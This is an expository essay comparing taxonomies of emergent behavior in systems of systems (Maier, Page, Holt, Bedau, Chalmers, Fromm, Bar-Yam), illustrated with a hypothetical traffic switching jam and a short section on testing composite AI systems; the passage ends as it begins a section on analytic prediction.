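# Types of emergent behavior in systems of systems, and which of them can be predicted

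## What has to be settled before a behavior can be classified

A system of systems is made up of parts, called constituent systems, that are each useful on their own and have their own operators. Road traffic is an everyday example, and the Internet and military air defense networks are the textbook ones. Systems engineers call behavior of the whole emergent when it cannot be found in any part taken in isolation. Emergent behavior is sometimes the reason for joining the systems, but it can also be unwanted, as in a traffic jam.

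Engineers sort emergent behavior into grades, such as simple, weak and strong, by how well they can predict it through analysis or simulation. Before grading a behavior, they have to settle where the system's boundary lies, what knowledge of its parts to assume, and what they are trying to predict. Otherwise, two competent people can give the same behavior different grades without disagreeing about any fact.

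### Which wholes are systems of systems

Taken literally, the term "system of systems" covers almost everything, even a personal computer, since its disk drive, monitor and processor are each systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) gave the term a narrower meaning. Engineers usually credit Maier with five characteristics of such systems, which *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems* (Sage and Cuppan, 2001) briefly defines.

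Road traffic has all five characteristics. Operational independence means that the parts can do useful work apart from the whole, as a car does when it carries its driver while the city's traffic lights are out. Managerial independence means that the parts actually do run separately, under their own owners and for their own purposes, and no one issues routes to all the drivers in a city. Evolutionary development means that the whole is never finished, since new roads, vehicles and navigation services keep being added. Emergent behavior means that the whole behaves in ways that no single part does, as when vehicles form flows and jams. Geographic distribution means that the parts are far apart and exchange mostly information, such as brake lights and radio reports, rather than large amounts of mass or energy.

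Of the five characteristics, Maier requires only operational and managerial independence for a system of systems. An air defense network under several independent commands therefore qualifies even if all of it sits on one ship, while a missile does not, because its motor, body and sensor have no separate uses or managers. He says distance only limits how tightly engineers can connect the parts. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online guide to the systems engineering body of knowledge, follows him and lists the five as "characteristics (not criteria)". Sage and Cuppan accept any system with all or most of them.

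Maier's stricter test is more useful for prediction because much of the difficulty comes from independence. He discusses a plan to give drivers live traffic information while controllers use the drivers' intended routes to tune the signals. Drivers buy their own cars and would probably share their routes voluntarily, while public bodies own the highways. A central designer could draw up a scheme that is excellent on paper, but Maier warns that the result may be worse than no system at all if drivers do not cooperate as planned.

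### Sums and emergent properties

Some properties of a whole are not emergent. *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence* (Axelsson, 2022) gives the example of a system's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts, however they are arranged. *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level* (Ryan, 2007) explains that addition, averaging and other linear operations give the same result in any order, so the result doesn't depend on how the parts are organized. An emergent property therefore needs some nonlinear interaction, which Ryan treats as necessary but not sufficient.

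A hundred cars spread over ten kilometers of single-lane road, one every hundred meters, drive freely, but the same cars on one kilometer, one every ten meters, crawl. Their number and combined weight are the same in both cases. The jam comes from the spacing and from each driver having to respond to the car ahead, so a driver alone on the road may be slow but cannot form a jam.

### Where the system ends

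Ryan describes emergence in terms of scope and resolution instead of levels. Writers on emergence usually place a traffic jam on one level and its cars on a level below, but Ryan finds this circular because people define the levels by their emergent properties. Scope is the set of components inside the boundary and the stretch of time being described. Resolution is the smallest difference that can be distinguished in the description. Moving from a car to traffic tends to change both, so the description covers more in less detail.

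He argues that only widening the scope can introduce anything new. If an analyst replaces the position of every car with a map colored by density, the scope stays the same and the resolution drops. Anyone with the original positions could compute the map, so any pattern it shows was already in the data. The pattern may have been very hard to spot, but that is a limitation of the analyst, not a property of the traffic. If the analyst instead keeps the resolution fixed and widens the scope from one car to a hundred, a jam can appear that no amount of detail about one car would reveal.

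One of Ryan's examples comes from cryptography. A secret-sharing scheme splits a secret number into pieces so that any *k* pieces recover it and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. If *k* = 2 and the secret is 7, the scheme draws a second number at random from 0 to 10, say 3, and computes q(x) = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder on division by 11. The first two pieces are q(1) = 10 and q(2) = 2. Their difference gives the slope (2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 once 11 is added back), and subtracting the slope from the first piece gives the secret (10 − 3 = 7). Someone who holds only the first piece learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits that piece with exactly one slope, so all eleven remain equally likely.

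Two pieces together contain the whole secret, but one piece alone contains none of it. Ryan uses the term "minimal macrostate" for the smallest set of components that still shows a given property. He admits that the definition would be trivial without this idea, because almost any property of a whole is absent from some sufficiently small part.

The minimal set can also be used to draw the system's boundary. Engineers typically draw it where the interactions look weakest, often without saying that they have made a choice. Ryan would have them start from the behaviors they care about, find the smallest set of components that produces each one, and take all those sets together as the system. The ability to open a door, for example, belongs to a key and a matching lock together, not to the key alone. Similarly, investigators who put only vehicles inside the boundary will look for the cause of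 a traffic jam in the drivers, when the smallest set that produces it may include a closed lane and a badly timed signal. The set also has to include a span of time, because a photograph of standing cars does not distinguish a jam from a red light. Nobody can check every way of dividing a system into components, so in practice the set may be larger than the true minimum.

### Who is looking, and what they know

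Ryan treats the minimal set as an objective feature of the system, the same for every observer. Axelsson starts instead from the observer, who has to choose the components and the behaviors of interest. He argues that the systems engineer picks the levels to suit a purpose, rather than finding them in nature, and that people with different purposes pick differently. For example, a highway operator who treats the highway as the whole system will count a diversion that clears it as a success. The county's system also includes the villages that the diverted cars now fill, so for the county the jam has only moved. Axelsson advises thinking in three levels: the environment, the system of interest within it, and the elements of that system.

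Surprise also depends on what the observer already knows. A behavior that surprises an engineer once may not do so again, and it may not surprise colleagues who have heard about it. Axelsson likewise treats the difficulty of deducing a behavior as relative to the observer's knowledge and computing power.

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues define emergence so that it doesn't depend on what an observer knows. They count a phenomenon as emergent if it is of a new kind compared with what the isolated parts show. One of their examples is deadlock, in which a computer system halts forever although each of its processes runs flawlessly alone. Nobody could explain deadlock at first. A full explanation came around 1970, and computer science students now learn how to deal with it. Under this definition, deadlock was emergent before it was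 explained and still is.

Once the levels have been chosen, as Kopetz and colleagues assume, whether a behavior is emergent does not seem to depend on what anyone knows. This barely weakens Axelsson's position, because whether somebody could have foreseen the behavior clearly does depend on what they know. Kopetz and colleagues themselves take the observer into account when they discuss design, where they sort emergent behavior into expected and unexpected.

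Anyone who claims that a behavior was foreseeable needs to specify who could have foreseen it, when, and what that person knew about the parts. In a system of systems, people often know less about the parts than it appears. Kopetz and colleagues note that engineers build most such systems from older and off-the-shelf components they know very little about. The owners of the constituent systems also keep changing them, and according to SEBoK the whole can then behave unpredictably even when engineers understand each constituent system well. Maier adds that developers tend to believe they control more than they do.

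### Four things one might want to predict

Even with the system and the observer settled, the question of whether anyone could have predicted a behavior is still ambiguous. A prediction may be about whether that kind of behavior is possible, the conditions under which it occurs, how often it occurs, or one particular occurrence.

Before a behavior can be classified as predictable or unpredictable, the classification has to name what is being predicted: that the behavior is possible, the conditions that produce it, how often it occurs, or whether it will occur at a given time. The same behavior can be predictable in some of these respects and not in others. For example, suppose a bridge has a single lane that can pass 1,800 cars an hour. Anyone who knows that cars queue when they cannot pass can foresee that jams are possible. The conditions can be calculated by subtraction, since if 2,000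 cars arrive in an hour, 200 are still waiting at the end of it. Estimating how often jams occur requires data, such as a year of traffic counts showing on how many mornings arrivals exceed 1,800 an hour, and the estimate holds only as long as drivers keep their habits. Whether a queue will form at 7:50 next Tuesday depends on who oversleeps and who brakes late, which a traffic department would not claim to know in advance.

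The same distinction applies to deadlock. In the booking system that Kopetz and colleagues describe, some processes lock the payment record and then the seat, while others lock the seat and then the payment record. Either group runs without trouble on its own. When the two are mixed, one process can hold the payment record while waiting for the seat, and another can hold the seat while waiting for the payment record, so neither ever finishes. This kind of failure and its conditions are fully known. But they argue that a single occurrence is unpredictable even in theory, because when two processes request the same lock at exactly the same time, the hardware enters an unstable state and nobody can calculate which process will get the lock. Strictly, this argument covers only exact ties. For other timings, a complete record would determine the outcome, though an engineer will rarely have one.

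The possible kinds of behavior are hardest to foresee in a combination that has never existed before. Ryan argues that prediction cannot be certain there, because it has to extrapolate nonlinearly from known cases, many nonlinear extrapolations fit the same cases, and only a trial can show which one is right. A well-founded expectation is still possible, and Ryan himself says that engineers design clocks, radios and airplanes for specific, predictable emergent properties. Prediction depends largely on experience with the type of system. *Emergence*, by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, reports the view that prediction is virtually impossible for a new type of system, and that real understanding comes from building several systems of the same type and watching them in operation.

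### Predictable in principle, and with the time and data at hand

Adcock and colleagues use the weather to separate theoretical from practical unpredictability. A forecaster could in theory compute the weather, but it is chaotic, so in practice no one can compute it beyond a limited accuracy. Kopetz and colleagues name more ordinary obstacles to predicting systems of systems: not knowing the system's full extent, not knowing the exact timing of interactions, and hidden channels, which are paths of influence that the designers did not record.

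Engineers also have limited time and money. If the necessary simulation will not finish in time, or nobody can measure the state of so many parts at once, Axelsson would have engineers treat the behavior as though it could not be deduced from the parts and study the whole system directly. This is a sensible working rule, but it does not show that the behavior is impossible to deduce. The traffic department cannot use a forecast of the 7:50 queue that takes until nine o'clock to compute, but a faster computer would change that. After an accident, a behavior that nobody could have predicted calls for a different response from one that went unpredicted because nobody paid for the measurement.

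### Composite AI systems

A composite AI system combines one or more AI models with tools, surrounding software, other agents or people. An example is a language model that can search the web, run code and hand tasks to other models. A composite AI system is a system of systems in Maier's sense only if its parts are useful on their own and managed independently, as when an AI agent relies on services that other companies run and update.

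For such a system, the classification determines what sort of testing can work. If analysis can find a hazard, the developer can look for it before release, for example by tracing what the model could do with each combination of tools it can reach. If the hazard appears only in operation, the developer needs a limited release, good records, continuous monitoring and a way to stop the system. SEBoK explains why end-to-end testing is difficult for systems of systems in general. The parts change on different schedules, nobody may have the funding or authority to test the whole, and a full test after every change costs too much. Often the only good measure of performance comes from operational data or from estimates based on modeling and simulation.

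## The competing taxonomies and how to translate between them

Systems engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have each sorted emergent behavior into grades. Most of their lists include "weak" and "strong" but define them differently. Mark Maier grades a behavior by the kind of model that reproduces it. The social scientist Scott Page grades it largely by whether the designers expected it, and philosophers mostly by whether anyone could deduce it from complete knowledge of the parts. A reader who applies one scheme's definition to another scheme's label may mistake an ordinary modeling problem for an event that nobody could have foreseen.

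The taxonomies can be compared by applying each to the same hypothetical traffic jam. A highway and a side road lead into the same city. The highway can carry 30 cars a minute and the side road 15, and 40 cars a minute arrive. A navigation company that the highway department doesn't control starts telling drivers which road has the shorter wait. It updates the advice every ten minutes and recommends the highway when the waits are equal. The department expects no lasting queue, because together the roads can carry 45 cars a minute.

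Suppose every driver follows the advice. In the first ten minutes, 400 cars take the highway, where 300 get through and 100 have to wait. The company then sends the next 400 to the side road, where 150 get through and 250 wait, while the highway empties. For the following twenty minutes the advice favors the highway, whose queue grows to 200 as the side road clears. Then 400 more drivers go to the side road, 250 of them wait, and the pattern repeats every half hour. In each half hour, 800 cars take the highway and 400 take the side road. The roads can carry 900 and 450 in that time, so on average neither is overloaded. Nobody in the department expected this switching jam, which they first saw when they simulated the service before its launch.

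### Maier: which model reproduces the behavior

Maier's four grades of emergent behavior are simple, weak, strong and spooky. They come from a 2015 volume on modeling and simulation for systems of systems, edited by Larry Rainey and Andreas Tolk, to which Maier contributed the chapter "The Role of Modeling and Simulation in System of Systems Development". Mittal and Risco-Martín give the definitions in *Simulation-based Complex Adaptive Systems*. Emergent behavior is simple if simplified models of the components predict it. For example, subtraction predicts the queue at an overloaded bridge. Behavior is weakly emergent if simulation reproduces it readily and consistently but simpler models do not. It is strongly emergent if it fits the known properties of the system but simulation reproduces it only inconsistently, with no explanation of why it appears when it does. It is spooky if it contradicts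 the known properties and no simulation can reproduce it, even one as complex as the real system.

The switching jam is weak on this scale because it appears in every run of the simulation but did not appear in the department's comparison of capacities. A control engineer might have predicted it without the simulation, since a system that reacts strongly to old information tends to swing back and forth, and the company's advice can be ten minutes old. If someone had predicted the jam on those grounds before the simulation, it would count as simple. The grade therefore depends on which models people had tried by a certain date, and anyone who records it should note the models and the date.

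A behavior can also move to a lower grade. Suppose that only some drivers follow the advice, and that the rest split two to one between the highway and the side road. The modelers don't know what share of drivers will follow the advice, so the simulation draws the share at random between 10 and 30 percent for each run. The jam now appears in about one run in four, and at first nobody can tell why, which makes it strong in Maier's sense. Then someone sorts the runs by that share and finds that the jam appears only when it is above 25 percent. With the share fixed at 28 percent, the jam appears every time, so it is now weak.

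A little algebra then explains the threshold. If a share *f* of the drivers obeys, the highway receives 400*f* + ⅔ × 400(1 − *f*) cars in the ten minutes during which the company recommends it. Only 300 can pass in that time, so a queue forms only if *f* is greater than ¼. Below that share, the waits stay equal and the advice never switches. Anyone who has the formula can predict whether there will be a jam without running a simulation, so for later projects of the same kind the jam counts as simple.

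Mittal and Risco-Martín describe in general terms how a strongly emergent property becomes weakly emergent. When a simulation with random inputs produces a strong property, and experts on the system confirm that it is consistent with what they know, modelers can formalize it and reproduce it consistently. Mittal and Risco-Martín say that it is then no longer "emergent" at all, which is hard to reconcile with their calling it weakly emergent. In practice, though, a strong behavior is often one whose controlling condition nobody has found yet.

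They also urge caution about the weak grade. Engineers often study a system of systems by connecting several simulators, one for each constituent system. Events can then reach a simulator in the wrong order, which may produce emergent behavior that the real system does not have. In the traffic case, a fault that delivered the advice ten minutes late could produce a switching jam on every run, even if the real company updated its advice every few seconds. Consistent reproduction is good evidence only once someone has checked that the timing in the simulation matches that on the road.

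The spooky grade is much harder to establish than to define. Someone would have to build a model as complex as the system and show that even this model fails to reproduce the behavior, while the owners of a system of systems keep changing its parts. Mittal and Risco-Martín cite the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who traced emergent behavior to an incomplete understanding of the system. If he was right, a behavior that contradicts the known properties mainly shows that the list of properties is wrong or incomplete, and "spooky" is best treated as a provisional grade.

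### Page and Holt: what the designers expected

Page distinguishes three types of emergence, which Adcock and colleagues adopt and describe in the SEBoK's article on emergence. Simple emergence comes from combining parts in an ordered, non-complex system. Their example is controlled flight, which requires the wings, propulsion and control system together. Page holds that only this type can be predicted. Designers expect weak emergence and want it or at least allow for it, but they cannot predict its actual level from the characteristics of the components. Strong emergence is unexpected, and people first observe it in simulation, in testing or, in the worst case, in real operation.

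Under Page's definition, the switching jam is strong only because the department did not expect it, while under Maier's the same jam is weak. If one of the department's engineers had listed "drivers may swing between the two roads" as a hazard but could not say how long the queues would get, the jam would be weak for Page too. Page's weak type covers behavior whose kind people can foresee but whose amount they cannot, and his strong type covers behavior whose kind they did not foresee.

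The difference can make two sources seem to disagree about facts. Adcock and colleagues write that systems of systems are particularly subject to strong emergence. *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems*, a teaching text from the Engineering Professors Council, describes most emergent behaviors in engineering as weak. Both can be right. When systems that different owners designed separately are first connected, they will often behave in ways that nobody expected, which is Page's strong emergence. Most of those behaviors still follow from the parts and their interactions, so they count as weak under the teaching text's definition.

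Adcock and colleagues give the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada as an example of strong emergence. They attribute this cascade of shutdowns to the design of the system rather than to failed equipment. The fact that nobody expected the cascade is enough to place it in Page's scheme but not in Maier's, where the grade depends on whether a simulation of the grid, with that day's loads and line conditions, would reliably produce the cascade. If it would, the emergence is weak in Maier's scheme, even though the blackout was catastrophic and unexpected.

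Page's simple type applies to ordered systems, so the grade partly describes the system rather than the behavior. Road traffic is a complex system, yet a transport department can predict the queue at an overloaded bridge by subtracting the bridge's capacity from the arriving traffic. Page's simple type leaves out this queue, but Maier's definition of simple emergence includes it, because a complex system may have some behaviors that a formula predicts and others that no formula does.

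The strictest version of the three types comes from *Dealing with Emergence in Model Based Engineering* (Holt, 2024), a Boeing engineer's talk to the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). Holt takes the types from the SEBoK but adds a condition to strong emergence. He defines it as behavior that nobody expected or could have predicted, even with error-free models built by experts, and that becomes evident only after engineers have built and tested the product. He says a model may reveal things that people miss, but only when the emergence is weak.

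The switching jam falls between Holt's definitions. It is not strong emergence, because it appeared in a model before the service went live. But his weak emergence has to be desirable and expected, and the jam was neither. His remark about what models can be used to detect puts it nearest to weak. The talk also uses "weak" in two ways. In the talk's abstract, weak emergence is what engineers achieve when they confidently design an airplane that can do things none of its parts can. In the body, the performance they can predict by analysis is simple emergence, and only the flight characteristics they have to test are weak. Readers who find "weak" in a document that follows Holt will have to check which sense is meant.

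His main example of harmful strong emergence is the F-15 fighter, whose vertical tail fins developed fatigue cracks soon after it entered service. The aircraft had more thrust for its weight than earlier fighters and could fly with its nose at a steeper angle to the oncoming air. At those angles, vortices struck the fins and loaded them far more heavily than the designers had expected. In his favorable example, the German shipyard Lürssen added two outer rudders to a torpedo boat because its main rudder lost effect at speed, and found by accident that they raised the top speed considerably.

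Whether the F-15's designers could have predicted the cracks is less clear than Holt suggests. They knew about the extra thrust, and Holt says they assumed the aircraft would operate much like earlier ones. It seems that somebody could have checked this assumption, for example by testing a model in a wind tunnel at steep angles. Holt warns that in hindsight people blame nearly all strong emergence on too little detail, skill or oversight, and that this is rarely the real cause. The warning is fair, because the relevant test is easy to name after an event but is one among thousands beforehand. That makes the behavior hard to find, but it doesn't mean that no analysis could have found it. Holt doesn't show that a wind-tunnel test would have missed the loads, so "unexpected" is the safer label for the F-15 cracks.

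### The philosophers: what follows from the parts

The philosopher Mark Bedau distinguishes nominal, weak and strong emergence. A property is nominally emergent if the whole can have it but a part cannot, such as a road having a queue 250 cars long. This is close to the general definition of an emergent property, so weakly and strongly emergent properties are also nominally emergent. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts but can be derived only by simulation. It is strongly emergent if it does not follow from those facts even in principle. Axelsson explains that a merely nominal property can be computed from a fixed description of the parts, while a weak one requires simulating the system over time, possibly for a period no one can know in advance.

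Bedau's weak emergence resembles Maier's, and the two often give the same verdict, but Maier's grade depends on whether the simplified models people had predicted the behavior, while Bedau's depends on whether any shorter derivation exists, even one nobody has found. The simple version of the switching jam has a shorter derivation, because the queues repeat every half hour and the threshold can be calculated with algebra. Strictly, then, Bedau would classify it as only nominal, even if the department first saw it in a simulation. A realistic version, with thousands of drivers who hear the advice at different moments and follow it only on some days, probably has no such shortcut and would be weak. Bedau's argument that some outcomes can be derived only by simulation matters for his test of weak emergence, but an engineer can use Maier's grades without accepting so strong a claim.

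David Chalmers, another philosopher, agrees with Bedau that strongly emergent behavior can't be deduced, even in principle, from the laws that govern the parts. He calls behavior weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given those laws. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* treats the two philosophers' definitions of weak emergence as the same, but a behavior can meet one without meeting the other. A forecaster may need a simulation to find tomorrow's rainfall and still not be surprised by the answer. The 25 percent threshold for the switching jam would surprise most people, although a single line of algebra yields it.

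Chalmers and Page use "weak" and "strong" in conflicting ways. The department did not expect the jam, and for that reason the jam counts as weak emergence in Chalmers's usage and strong emergence in Page's. An engineer who reads both literatures without noticing the difference in usage will think that they disagree about what a simulation can do.

Strong emergence in the philosophical sense may be very rare. According to Axelsson, Chalmers believes in only one case, the emergence of consciousness in the brain. INCOSE slides that present the same taxonomy include the question "does this even exist at all?" in their definition of the strong class. A systems engineer can leave the dispute open in practice. The usual problem in highway and power grid incidents is that nobody had complete knowledge of the parts, and no such incident gives reason to think that this knowledge would have been useless.

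Even people who follow the philosophers use "weak" differently. The Engineering Professors Council calls traffic flow patterns weakly emergent because they are predictable in theory but practically impossible to compute. Bedau uses the term for behavior that a simulation can compute. If students who learn the Council's definition later work with people who use Maier's, they will expect simulation to fail on weak emergence while their colleagues expect it to succeed.

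Carroll and Parola (2024) avoid the confusion about expectation by leaving it out of their definition of emergence. They describe emergence through how a system's state changes over time and how the whole is divided into parts, and they try to characterize the relation between levels without calling anything "novel" or "unexpected". They then sort the varieties by whether the higher level has any new ingredients. The resulting classification is the same for every observer, which is an advantage in physics. But someone judging whether a developer could have anticipated a hazard would have to add information about what the developer knew.

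### Bar-Yam: properties of the whole ensemble

The complexity researcher Yaneer Bar-Yam uses "strong" in another way. He distinguishes emergent behavior, in which the parts' properties fail in some way to capture a property of the system, from the historical appearance of a new kind of system. He divides emergent behavior into four types, which Fromm summarizes. Type 0 compares the whole with its parts in isolation. Type 1, which is weak emergence, adds the parts' positions. Types 2 and 3 are both strong. Type 2 involves a constraint on all the parts collectively, and Type 3 covers properties that a system has only in relation to its environment, such as a key's ability to open a particular lock.

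Parity is an example of a constraint on an ensemble. Computers store data as bits, each 0 or 1, and often add an extra bit so that the number of ones is always even. With four bits, this rule allows eight of the sixteen possible rows: 0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111. In these eight rows, any three of the bits take on all eight of their possible combinations exactly once, so they are as evenly distributed as they would be without the rule. An observer who studied only single bits, pairs or triples would therefore find no trace of the rule, because it constrains only the four bits together.

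Parity fits Bar-Yam's description of strong emergence because it is found neither in the parts nor in the interactions between them. Fromm calls this notion of strength a bit idiosyncratic. It has nothing to do with how hard a behavior is to predict. Anyone who knows the rule and sees three bits can work out the fourth by addition, so for Maier this is about the simplest kind of emergence.

The example shows a weakness of testing. If a hazard depends on a condition that all four components must meet together, tests of every component, pair and triple may pass without revealing it. Calling a behavior "strong" in Bar-Yam's sense is therefore a warning to examine the whole system, even when the behavior is easy to calculate once someone does. The switching jam, on the other hand, is Type 1, because one can work out the queue directly from each car's position and the rule for the advice.

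### Fromm: grades by feedback

Fromm, a computer scientist, sorts emergence into four types by the feedback in the system and says how predictable each type is. This would be useful if it worked, because an engineer could draw the feedback loops of a planned system and know how predictable the system would be before building or simulating anything.

Type I emergence has no feedback from the whole to its parts. In its intentional form, the function of a machine such as a clock or steam engine emerges from the arrangement of its parts, each of which has a fixed role. The unintentional form includes the pressure of a gas, the slope of a sand pile and chain reactions in which one part sets off the next. Fromm rates the intentional form as predictable.

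In Type II, which Fromm also calls weak emergence, the pattern that the parts create influences the parts in turn. The movement of a flock affects how each bird flies, and the price that results from trading changes how much people buy and sell. Fromm considers such behavior predictable in principle, though not in every detail. He expects stable patterns when the feedback is negative, because it counteracts deviations. Positive feedback amplifies deviations and leads to fads, market bubbles and the dominance of one keyboard layout or operating system over its rivals.

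Type III combines several feedbacks. In stock markets, for example, rising prices attract imitators for a while and then deter buyers. Zebra stripes and the evolutionary leaps after a mass extinction also belong to this type, which Fromm rates as chaotic or not predictable. Type IV is strong emergence, in which an entirely new kind of system with its own roles arises, and he calls it unpredictable even in principle.

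Fromm's verdicts on predictability do not hold up well, because the number of feedback loops in a system does not determine whether its behavior can be predicted without simulating every step. For example, he places all the patterns of the Game of Life in Type III. The game is a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about how many of their neighbors are alive. Its best-known pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can calculate where it will be after a million steps if nothing gets in its way.

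Fromm's verdicts also mix predictions about a kind of outcome with predictions about a particular occurrence. With keyboards and operating systems, for example, an economist may well foresee that one product will take the whole market but not which one, because small accidents at the start decide the winner. Fromm comes close to making this distinction when he says that Type II is predictable "though not in every detail", but he gives each type a single verdict in his comparison table.

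The switching jam is Type II, because the queues affect the company's advice and the advice moves the queues. A longer wait on one road sends drivers to the other, so the feedback is negative. According to Fromm this should produce a stable pattern, but the delay of up to ten minutes keeps the queues swinging. Feedback diagrams are still worth drawing, since they show where such swings could arise. An engineer should use them to decide what to simulate, and assign the grade after the simulation.

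### One jam under seven schemes

The table compares the schemes. The last column shows how each one classifies the switching jam, given that the department did not expect it and first saw it in a simulation.

| Scheme | Lowest grade | "Weak" | "Strong" | Other grades | The switching jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maier | Simple: simplified models predict it | Simulation reproduces it reliably, simplified models do not | Fits the known properties, but simulation reproduces it erratically | Spooky: contradicts the known properties, and no simulation reproduces it | Weak |
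| Page, as in Adcock and colleagues | Simple: predictable, in ordered systems | Expected, but its amount is unpredictable | Unexpected until simulation, test or operation | None | Strong |
| Holt | Simple: intended, and analysis predicts it | Desirable and expected, but not fully predictable | Unexpected, and nobody could have predicted it | None | No exact fit, nearest to weak |
| Bedau | Nominal: the whole can have it, a part cannot | Follows from the parts, but only by simulation | Does not follow from the parts even in principle | None | Weak if there is no shortcut, otherwise nominal |
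| Chalmers | None | Unexpected, given the laws of the parts | Not deducible even in principle | None | Weak |
| Fromm | Type I: no feedback from whole to parts | Type II: feedback from whole to parts, predictable in principle | Type IV: a new kind of system, unpredictable in principle | Type III: many feedbacks, unpredictable or chaotic | Type II |
| Bar-Yam | Type 0: the whole against isolated parts | Type 1: the parts and their positions account for it | Types 2 and 3: belongs to the ensemble, or to the system in its environment | None | Type 1 |

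A label in one taxonomy rarely determines the label in another. If a report calls a behavior strong in Page's sense, the behavior was unexpected, but it could still have any of Maier's four grades. It could even be simple, if a formula would have predicted it but nobody applied the formula. To find the grade, the reader has to find out from the record which models the developers ran beforehand, what those models predicted, and whether repeated simulations agree.

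Translating from Maier's grades to the other taxonomies takes equally specific information. A behavior that is weak for Maier may be strong, weak or simple for Page, depending on what the designers expected and what they could work out in advance. For Bedau it is nominal or weak, depending on whether a shortcut exists that nobody has found. Maier's strong grade has no match among the philosophers' categories. A behavior that appears in one simulation run in four, for unknown reasons, may still follow from the parts, as it did in the example with partly obedient drivers. Philosophical strong emergence, if it exists, would be closer to Maier's spooky grade, since even a complete simulation of the parts would fail to produce it. Unlike spooky behavior, though, it would not have to contradict what people know about the parts.

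The worst confusion arises when a developer says after an accident that the behavior was "strongly emergent" and therefore nobody could have foreseen it. In Page's scheme, "strongly emergent" means that the developer did not foresee the behavior, which nobody disputes. The claim that nobody could have foreseen it holds only under Holt's definition or the philosophers', and it needs separate evidence.

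### Two meanings of "surprising"

"Surprising" also has two meanings. In a list of grades that runs simple, weak, strong and surprising, it corresponds to Maier's spooky grade, meaning behavior that contradicts the known properties of the parts and that no model reproduces. In ordinary engineering prose, it means that somebody did not expect the behavior. Spooky behavior would force engineers to revise what they believe about the parts, while unexpected behavior may only require them to run a model they already have.

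Adcock and colleagues cite a distinction from Charles François's encyclopedia of systems and cybernetics. Some properties are unexpected because the observer has incomplete data about the phenomenon, and others because nobody can derive them in advance from the behavior of the parts. The switching jam is of the first kind. The department knew the capacities and the number of arrivals but had not considered how often the advice changed. With that fact, it could have worked out the queues on paper.

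Since surprise depends on the observer, Kopetz and colleagues keep it separate from the type of emergence. They classify emergent behavior as expected or unexpected and as beneficial or detrimental, which gives four combinations. The switching jam was unexpected and detrimental for the highway department, but an engineer at the navigation company who had seen the same thing in another city would have expected it.

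### Should a scale replace the grades?

Axelsson doubts that emergence should be divided into distinct grades. Nominal, weak and strong emergence differ in how hard it is to deduce the behavior, so he finds it more natural to treat emergence as a continuum and ask how emergent a phenomenon is rather than whether it is emergent.

He takes his measure from computational complexity theory, which describes how the time a calculation needs grows with the size of its input, here the number of parts and the relations between them. Averaging the speeds of 30 cars takes about 30 steps, and comparing every pair of cars takes 435. If each of 30 components can be on or off, checking every combination means checking more than a billion cases. Faster hardware helps with some of these calculations more than others. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could compare every pair among roughly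 32 times as many cars, but it could check every combination for only about ten more components.

Axelsson recognizes that growth rates are not enough. The theory ignores constant factors, which can differ enormously between observers with different computers, prior knowledge and ways of describing the system. For weak emergence, the starting state also matters, because a phenomenon may appear after ten simulated minutes from one state and after a year from another.

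Engineers can use a scale of this kind to compare designs, and Axelsson suggests that they evaluate the strength of emergence when they choose between alternatives. In the traffic case, the company could split drivers two to one between the highway and the side road instead of sending them all to the same one. The highway would then receive about 27 cars a minute and the side road about 13. Engineers could tell that no lasting queue would form just by checking that each flow is below its road's capacity. With the original design, they have to follow the queues step by step. Both designs use the same roads and drivers, but the behavior of the split design is much easier to deduce, which is a good reason to prefer it.

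The choice also affects how engineers control the system afterwards. Axelsson thinks a fixed design may be enough where emergence is only nominal, but that weak emergence will plausibly require active control with feedback. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he words as requiring a controller to be at least as complex as what it controls. A design that is harder to predict will therefore probably cost more to run.

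Axelsson's continuum works well for ordering behaviors within Maier's simple and weak grades, where the obstacle is effort, but it leaves out too much to replace the grades. It measures the effort of deducing a behavior from facts the observer already has, and in a system of systems the necessary facts are often missing. If the department has never heard of the navigation company, no amount of computing time will let it predict the jam, yet the missing fact does not move the jam further along the scale. The same is true of a simulation that gives a different answer on every run because the modelers overlooked a condition. The scale also has no units. Axelsson calls complexity theory a suitable basis "in principle" but does not assign a value to any real system.

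A related problem is that Axelsson would have engineers treat a behavior as strongly emergent whenever a project lacks the time or data to deduce it, even if the behavior is only weakly or nominally emergent. They would then model how the properties of the whole affect one another. The highway department, for example, might use last year's records to relate the length of the queue at seven o'clock to its length at eight, without modeling individual drivers.

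The rule should not change the grade, though. A simulation too slow to steer live traffic can still show, in the months before launch, that the service will make the queues swing. If the department had recorded the grade as "strong" because the simulation was too slow for the control room, a later reader would conclude that no simulation could have predicted the swings. The record should give the grade as weak and state separately that the simulation was too slow for live use.

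### The meaning of the grades from here on

From here on, "simple", "weak", "strong" and "spooky" have Maier's meanings, unless "strong" is explicitly used in the philosophers' sense. Maier's grades are useful here because each depends on something people can check: whether a simplified model predicted the behavior, whether simulation reproduces it, whether it does so on every run, and whether the behavior conflicts with what people know about the parts. Page's types depend on what the designers had in mind, which is harder to reconstruct after an accident, and the designers may have reason to misremember it. Identifying strong emergence in the philosophers' sense would require complete knowledge of the parts, which no operator of a system of systems has.

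A drawback of Maier's scheme is that a grade can change whenever somebody writes a better model, so each grade needs a date and a list of the models tried. Whether the behavior was expected, and by whom, is recorded separately. So is the prediction target, because a simulation may produce a jam on every run and still be no use for predicting which cars will be stuck in it. For the highway department, the full entry would read: switching jam, weak at the time of the pre-launch simulation, not shown by the comparison of capacities, unexpected by the department, occurrence and half-hour cycle predicted for the case in which every driver obeys.

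## Testing whether analysis alone predicts the behavior

A behavior is simple if a simplified model predicts it. To test for this, an engineer writes down the steps each part can take and the interactions the design permits. Sometimes a formula then gives the answer. For example, subtracting an overloaded bridge's capacity from the rate at which traffic arrives gives the rate at which the queue grows. If there is no formula, a person or a program can check every state that the parts of a small model can reach together.

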